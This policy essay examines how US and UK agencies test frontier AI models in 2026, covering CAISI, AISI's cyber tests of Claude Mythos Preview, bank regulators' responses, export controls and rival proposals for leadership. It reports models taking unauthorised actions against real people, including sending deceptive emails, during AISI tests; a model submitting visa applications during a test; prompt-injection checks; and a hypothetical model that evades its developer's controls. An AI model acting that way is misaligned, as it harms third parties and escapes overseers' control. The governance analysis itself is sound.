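Obernolte has described a different arrangement, in which CAISI tests models for other agencies, which then make the decisions. In January 2026 he called its evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", MeriTalk reported. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemistry tests made in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the tests as a way to help government agencies judge the risk of models. An agency with a few chemists could use such tests instead of developing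 its own.

People can ignore a shared service. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes but cannot regulate airlines or aircraft makers, has a partial solution to this problem. When it makes a recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, the Secretary must reply formally within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Congress could require the same of a regulator that receives a warning from CAISI. The board can also demand evidence, whereas CAISI sees unreleased models only if developers agree.

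The remaining option is for each agency to run its own tests. It would be wasteful for ten agencies to all measure how well a model can hack, though a second team might be worth paying for where a missed danger could be catastrophic. Separate testing makes more sense for products. A bank supervisor might want to know whether a payment agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, and a medical regulator might want to know whether a chatbot notices signs of a stroke. Either could write its own tests and run them with Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, which others already use. A handful of engineers could do this with people who know the industry.

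The shortage of testers is a good reason to concentrate tests of dangerous capabilities in a central body, but it isn't a good reason to keep sectoral regulators out of testing altogether. A regulator with nobody who understands the tests can't tell whether the central body tested the right thing.

### Combining one agency's expertise with another's authority

*Pooling Powers*, a 2015 article by the law professor Daphna Renan, uses the term "pooling" for this kind of cooperation, in which the executive branch combines the resources of different agencies, such as one agency's expertise and another's legal authority, to do things that neither could do alone. For example, CAISI can test a model but can't give a bank orders, so a bank supervisor, which has that authority but may be unable to test the model itself, could act on CAISI's results.

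Congress gives each agency limited powers for particular purposes, and Renan also warns that pooling them may get around those limits and make it harder to tell who is responsible. A bank supervisor that relied on CAISI would still need authority under its own statute and would have to defend the decision as its own. Pooling can't create a power that none of the agencies has.

The main American example for frontier models is the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, launched it in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. NIST (2024) described the institute's role as "centralizing" expertise from across the government. The Energy Department's laboratories have nuclear weapons expertise and secure computers, the National Security Agency (NSA) has hacking expertise,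 and the institute had the agreements with developers. Staff from these agencies could test the same model without moving into a single agency.

TRAINS mostly combined different kinds of expertise and focused much less on the regulators who might use the results. The same is true of CAISI's current remit, published in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The remit lists the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as bodies to coordinate with. The list isn't exhaustive, but it includes neither the FDA nor any bank supervisor.

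Britain has a more complete chain. AISI measures what a model can do, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) turns the findings into advice for organisations. The financial authorities then point banks to that advice and can use their existing rules if a bank does nothing.

### What Mythos could do to a bank

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of these arrangements. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations. The law firm CMS quotes the company as saying that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser".

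None of Anthropic's examples was specific to banks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. But banks and their customers use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else. In one example, a browser flaw let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

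The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and Mythos wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The tests can't show which banks are weakly defended. Bank supervisors know much more about that, so they and AISI each had only part of the information needed to judge the danger.

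### How the financial authorities responded

Within days of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest American banks. Canada's bank supervisor emailed a warning to banks' technology chiefs that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of a resilience group that it runs with the industry. The UK Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the NCSC would attend, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). In May, Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 countries, at the request of the Bank of England's governor.

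The American authorities warned about a model they could not examine. A week after the meeting with the banks, the Treasury was still seeking access, according to Semafor. A CNBC report, reposted as *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), found that the Fed had no access for at least three months and was still asking for it on 15 July. By then Anthropic had given the model to some 200 organisations. JPMorgan Chase was among the first, so it could test its software with a model that its supervisor had never used.

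Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor at the Fed, had been asking other parts of the government to give the Fed and other institutions access to Mythos. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he told the Senate. The Fed needed the model to check its own systems and to understand the threat to banks. It could ask JPMorgan, which had access, what Mythos had found, but banks without access would have had nothing to report.

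A shortage of testers doesn't explain the delay. CMS reports that access stayed narrow after the White House asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely, and the company was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. CAISI was in touch with Anthropic from the start. If it had run a shared service with a duty to brief bank supervisors, the Fed could have had test results in April, even without access to the model.

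In May the Fed and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The pause was sensible if the same engineers had to answer examiners and fix the flaws, but it also meant supervisors learned less about which banks were fixing which flaws. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on 1 May that the Fed would consider how to supervise banks "as we learn more about this tool", as quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers.

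British authorities were better informed. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Bank of England's governor cited an AISI evaluation in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that the Bank of England's July review of financial stability also drew on AISI's tests, and that the Bank of England planned to consult on how firms manage cyber risk.

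Financial authorities abroad also used AISI's results. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, based part of a bulletin on them. The bulletin gives Mythos a pass rate of 68.6% on expert tasks, slightly below the 73% in AISI's own post. As a shared service should, AISI saved all these bodies from having to build their own hacking tests, but they would all have repeated any serious mistake it made.

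### What the authorities could not require

Better information did not give the British authorities much more power over the developer. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury asked banks and other regulated firms to fix flaws faster, watch their suppliers and deal with systems that no longer get security updates, but they asked nothing of AI companies. According to a footnote, the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations" even for banks.

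Britain has a law that lets financial regulators set rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. In April, MPs criticised the Treasury for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Designation would help with a model that banks depend on, but it would do less about Mythos, because the main fear was that an attacker would use such a model against a bank that had never bought it.

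The financial authorities could tell banks to repair their software, but they had no clear power to make Anthropic hand over the model, share its list of flaws or delay a release. They also couldn't make the company behind a faulty browser fix it sooner. Pooling would have given them AISI's or CAISI's knowledge, but those offices lacked these powers too.

### Why test results are hard to pass on

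An agency with useful results may be unable to share them, partly because of trade secrets. A developer that volunteers a model for testing may reveal how its safeguards work, and the tester will usually have promised to keep that confidential. Developers also have to consider what a regulator might later be forced to release. The Canadian supervisor's email about Mythos, for example, became public through an access-to-information request.

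Classification is a different barrier. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but under a June 2026 executive order, CISA, the Treasury and the NSA are developing a classified test of models' hacking skills. A bank examiner or medical reviewer without a security clearance can't read the results, and one with a clearance can't share them with the bank or hospital. Officials can write an unclassified version, but deciding what it may contain takes time.

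Agencies also face limits on using information for a purpose other than the one they collected it for. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 largely barred agencies from using companies' threat reports to regulate those companies' lawful activities, because Congress wanted companies to report threats without fear of punishment. In Britain, financial regulators generally can't pass on confidential information about a firm without its consent unless a legal exception applies. That could stop a supervisor from telling AISI how a particular bank defends its network, which AISI would need to know to build a more realistic test.

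These rules have good reasons behind them, but together they can leave a regulator without the information it needs to use its authority. Suppose a developer uses its own model to find a flaw in an operating system that runs thousands of hospital infusion pumps. It tells CAISI in confidence and warns the company that makes the operating system. Since 2023, the FDA has had the power to require makers of connected devices to plan for such flaws, but nobody tells the FDA about this one. CAISI's staff may not know that the pumps use that system. The FDA learns of the flaw six weeks later from a public notice, which attackers can read at the same time, and only then starts asking which pumps are affected.

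The FDA needed the name and version of the operating system, an idea of how serious the flaw was, and the date when a fix would be ready. It did not need the model, the developer's test methods or instructions for using the flaw. An agreement could let CAISI share the facts the FDA needed under the same secrecy rules that bind CAISI's own staff, and developers could accept that condition before handing over a model. The FDA could then have worked out which pumps were affected and had their makers ready to install the fix on the day it came out.

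## Who should lead: the American dispute of 2026

No American statute makes an agency responsible for examining frontier models before release, so the job goes to whichever office the President or a cabinet secretary chooses. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main government contact for AI testing and told it to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to a hearing paper by the House Science Committee (2026). By October 2026 a Pentagon undersecretary was in charge of building the system through which developers would report incidents, and a task force under the director of national intelligence was overseeing developers' safety pledges.

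Official documents and named officials establish most of what happened in between. Accounts of why it happened come mainly from unnamed sources, some of whom presumably wanted one side to win.

### Testing agreements in May

On 5 May CAISI announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so five of the main American developers now had agreements with the same civilian office.

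That office had a new director, Chris Fall. The White House had removed his predecessor, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

By 11 May the announcement had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. The department gave no explanation. The agreements probably remained in effect, since CAISI was still testing models in July.

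The same day, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in The Washington Post, reported that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. The report relied on two anonymous sources, and the phrase "knife fight", which other outlets repeated, came from one person. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* adds that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, wanted a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials resisted, and a third group of aides feared that any regulation would slow the industry down. Nobody has shown a connection between this dispute and the missing web page.

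### A cancelled order, then a signed one

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but postponed it hours beforehand "because I didn't like certain aspects of it", and said he was concerned about competition with China, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. People who knew the draft told CyberScoop that, under its terms, developers would voluntarily give the government 90 days' access to a new model before releasing it. The NSA would run classified tests, and the Treasury would arrange for AI companies to share information with defenders of critical infrastructure. The Next Web describes a draft that gave CAISI a formal mandate. The two accounts may concern different versions.

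Trump signed the final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It cut the 90 days to 30 and divided the work as follows:

| Job | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified tests, the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and the voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and NIST's director |
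| Decide that a model is covered | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others from the defence department |
| Set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA |

The Commerce Department had run the testing agreements, but its only role in the new tests is to give advice through NIST. The order does not require the NSA's director to consult the department about whether a model is covered, and it never mentions CAISI.

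The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, and Commerce has no vote in it, but it is unclear which decision this means. The phrase follows clauses about setting the threshold and about sharing results with developers and researchers. It more likely means that the director decides which models are covered, but in a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took it to mean that the director decides when to share results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

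The classified tests cover only hacking skills, so the order left CAISI's 2025 instructions on biological and chemical risks in place. It adds nothing on those subjects or on models that escape control. It also gives no named role to bank supervisors or the FDA, though it requires CISA to help community banks and rural hospitals get defensive tools and, where appropriate, access to covered models.

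Participation is voluntary. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", so the government's head start may end well before the public release.

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials can't use that section as the legal basis for a licence. They can still require one under another law, because the order doesn't change agencies' existing legal powers.

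### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order. The story, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those who gave the instruction. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman said on the record only that many agencies were contributing.

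The halt in the center's reports is better documented than the reasons for it. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News found that the center was still not publishing its research.

Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish where possible. He pointed out that CAISI's published tests had shown American businesses the security weaknesses of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

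### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department used one of the legal powers that the order had left alone. Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence without making a rule for everyone. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company can't easily check the nationality of every chatbot user. Anthropic disabled access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*.

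Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubts that it was lawful. Export rules can cover the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner. A model's answers are released to users, but the letter restricted the models themselves. The department's own export bureau had also said that potential access is not a release.

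By 27 June the department had let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Lutnick later withdrew the export restrictions altogether in a post on X, which Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes.

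Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI seems to have had little influence, though it is in the same department. Transformer reports that CAISI tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline and that Fall was briefed, but that the decision resulted from a contest among people close to the President. CAISI also had only a minor role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

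Much about the motives is uncertain. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. It also reported that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, who had no direct responsibility for testing. The White House said the two men were working closely together. The Brennan Center notes that the restriction raised questions about whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon played a part. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. That makes the suspicion reasonable, but it is not evidence of why Lutnick signed the letter.

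### A framework that the public cannot read

On 4 August officials showed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people familiar with the briefing, whose accounts Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

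By these accounts, a covered model must be closed, at the state of the art and a risk to national security, but nobody has clearly defined the last two conditions. Developers would submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and various officials, rather than a single agency, would review it. Developers' own staff would have limited access to the model during that time, which could reduce the risk from internal use before release.

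The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, though Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer their models. Smaller American developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

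### A pledge and a task force

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign. The signatories promised to monitor what their models can do, stop them from breaking into other systems, submit to outside evaluation and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing these promises. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". When he listed the agencies that would go after people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

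In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the pledge as a path to self-regulation but noted that it left questions open. ABC News reported that the administration did not say how it would monitor whether the companies kept the pledge.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four is from Commerce, which signed the testing agreements, or the Treasury, which gained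 a leading role under the June order.

The Force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but no new rule backed the warning. On 15 October the Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the President's outside science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

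Michael is responsible for the incident reporting system, and Clayton and Cairncross run a group on the companies' pledge. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about this, so the claim still depends on their accounts. If they are right, the center answers in practice to that office rather than to its formal boss. Critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the President will bring it more attention and money.

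The Force met the six signatories on 3 December and set dates. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene the board committee that reviews compliance. These dates come from a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts on time may also have to wait a month for the standards needed to judge the company.

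### The case for Commerce

CAISI already has qualified staff and agreements with the developers. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led research on aligning models at OpenAI.

Commerce officials also argue that companies cooperate with CAISI because it is civilian, and that an evaluation centre run by an intelligence agency would scare developers away and make other countries see safety testing as a weapon. OpenAI's public support for a stronger CAISI fits this argument. But the NSA was already testing Mythos in the spring, according to people cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), and in August the companies accepted a framework that gives the NSA a leading role. American developers evidently will work with intelligence agencies, at least when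 refusing might bring another letter like the one Anthropic received. The argument about other countries is stronger, because a European bank has good reason to trust a published test more than a foreign intelligence service's assurance.

The main objection to giving Commerce the lead is that it exists to promote American business. Its stated mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity", which may conflict with telling a successful company to hold back its best product. Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because the commission did both for nuclear power.

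The department did not look too soft on industry in June, when it effectively took two of the world's leading models off the market. But the same week that Anthropic's models were offline, Lutnick was in Europe for the G7 summit, leading talks on wider access to advanced models. A secretary who can restrict a model and also bargain over who gets it may be tempted to use restrictions as leverage in the bargaining, though nobody has shown that Lutnick did.

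Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI from Commerce to the Energy, State or defence department, according to Transformer. Energy has the best claim because of its nuclear weapons laboratories, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it isn't neutral either. A separate office within Commerce, with its own budget and a legal duty to publish, would be a smaller change. It would protect the testers from the department's trade officials, but not from a secretary who ignored their results.

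### The case for the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies know things that no civilian office does. For example, if the NSA has learned which water systems a hostile government is trying to break into, it can test whether a new model would make those break-ins easier, while CAISI could test only the model's general hacking ability.

Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have early access to the best hacking tools. That is a strong argument for access, but Himes also wanted Commerce to have a role and did not argue that the intelligence agencies should lead.

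Intelligence agencies also have isolated computers and long experience of handling dangerous material. Nolan reports that in July, during hacking tests by Britain's AISI, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. A military laboratory could make the same mistake, but it would be more used to working with networks that have no outside connection.

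Secrecy is the usual objection. Representative Trahan, whose bill would put a regulator in Commerce, argued that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". If the NSA's director decides that a model is not covered, outsiders may never learn that the agency considered it. Congress's intelligence committees can ask about such decisions in private, which is a real check, but hospitals and smaller developers can't see the answers.

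The NSA also has its own conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. If a model finds a new flaw in a common operating system, the agency can have the flaw fixed or keep it for later use. In 2017 hackers disrupted British hospitals with a stolen NSA tool that exploited a Windows flaw the agency had kept secret. The White House has a process for deciding when to disclose flaws, but the June order does not settle how that process applies to flaws the government finds while testing a developer's model.

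Britain's arrangements partly answer both objections. Its National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, yet it publishes advice that banks and hospitals use every day. AISI, a civilian body, took on a former GCHQ official as interim director in 2025. Secret knowledge can therefore reach the public through people whose job is to publish it.

This suggests that the intelligence agencies should contribute without leading. They can lend a civilian tester analysts and secure computers and warn it about particular threats, as some of them began to do in the TRAINS taskforce of 2024. A civilian office would find it much harder to make the NSA as open as itself. However, the NSA would have to run any test that depends on secret methods from start to finish.

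Trump may have wanted Clayton, a lawyer who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, more than he wanted Clayton's agency. If so, the appointment is weaker evidence about intelligence agencies than it seems, and the arrangement could change when Clayton leaves.

### The case for an industry body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit, member-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. The SEC supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Bessent and Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as head of Google DeepMind this summer, have both favoured a body on this model for frontier AI. Clayton knows the model well from his time at the SEC and may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards,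 according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

Pay is a strong argument for a private body. Most federal salaries are below $200,000, and an experienced AI researcher can earn several times that from a developer. A private body can set its own salaries and charge developers to cover them. It could also hire within weeks and wouldn't lose its budget in a dispute over appropriations.

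An AI body could probably change its tests quickly too, but changing its rules would take longer if it followed FINRA closely. The SEC can take up to 240 days to review a FINRA rule it has doubts about, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. The AI body would need permission to update technical tests without waiting for approval of each one.

Capture is a bigger danger for AI than for stockbroking. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm provides much of its funding. A body for frontier developers might have six members, and if two of them withheld their fees, it could lose a third of its income. The members might also agree on standards that suit them and burden start-ups.

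Supporters can point to nuclear power, where American plant operators responded to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident by creating and paying for an institute that inspects and grades their plants. They had reason to take it seriously, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Frontier developers are in a similar position. But the nuclear institute had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants, which the AI companies' pledge lacks. Nuclear operators also rarely competed for the same customers, while AI developers are racing one another.

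The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body, but courts have accepted such bodies when a government agency stays in control. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body that could block a model's release on its own would face the same objection. Congress could avoid it by letting the body test models and recommend action while a federal official made the decision, much as private auditors would refer a dangerous model to the Commerce Secretary under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. In an emergency, the official would have to be ready to decide within hours.

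Without a statute, companies could leave such a body. They might also break competition law if they agreed among themselves to delay new models, which may be one reason to involve the FTC's chairman.

A FINRA for AI would still need a government agency to oversee it, as the SEC oversees FINRA. That agency would approve its rules, review its decisions and notice if it was too lenient with its members. Commerce, the intelligence director and perhaps the Treasury could all seek that role, so the proposal addresses who should employ the testers but does not settle which agency should lead.

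### Which failures came from divided authority

It is easy to blame the confusion of 2026 on having too many agencies involved. That explains some of it.

| What went wrong | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| CAISI and the group under the June order both had reason to test hacking skills, with no public plan for combining their work | Divided authority |
| Anthropic and its critics dealt with Commerce, the Treasury and several White House offices at once | Divided authority, and no law naming a lead |
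| Most users lost two leading models for more than two weeks | No suitable law, and a decision by one department alone |
| CAISI lost a director within days and stopped publishing | Politics, with no law to protect the office |
| The public can't read the August framework | A choice by the administration |
| Nobody can make a company keep its pledge | No law |

Duplicate tests aren't necessarily a failure if the two teams reach their conclusions independently and then compare them, but there is no public evidence that anyone planned this.

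The export controls are the most important case, but divided authority explains them poorly, because one department acted under its own powers without waiting for the others. Merging the agencies would not have helped, since CAISI and the export bureau already reported to the same secretary. A duty to consult might have helped. If Lutnick had needed a written opinion from CAISI and the NSA before restricting a model, or within a few days of doing so in an emergency, he would at least have had to explain why he disagreed with them.

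A law written for frontier models would have helped more. Lutnick used export controls, which depend on a user's nationality, on a model whose danger had little to do with nationality. Under such a law, he could have ordered the company to fix a particular safeguard, or paused the model for everyone for a fixed period and then defended the order in court. Each of the December bills would create some power of this kind.

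Even under a clear statute, a president could appoint a weak head to the new office or quietly tell it what to find. Congress can make such pressure harder to hide, for example by requiring the office to publish its results within a set time and to tell Congress why it withheld any. Politics was also part of the reason no such law existed. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

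Suppose one of the new auditors finds in January that a model has learned to evade its developer's controls. The auditor would presumably tell the company, whose board committee may not have met yet. The company could then report the problem to Michael's system, if it is running, to Clayton's group, to CAISI under its testing agreement, or to the NSA, whose classified tests may not cover it. California law might require a report to a state office. No federal law would require the company to tell any of these bodies, or require the first one told to inform the others.
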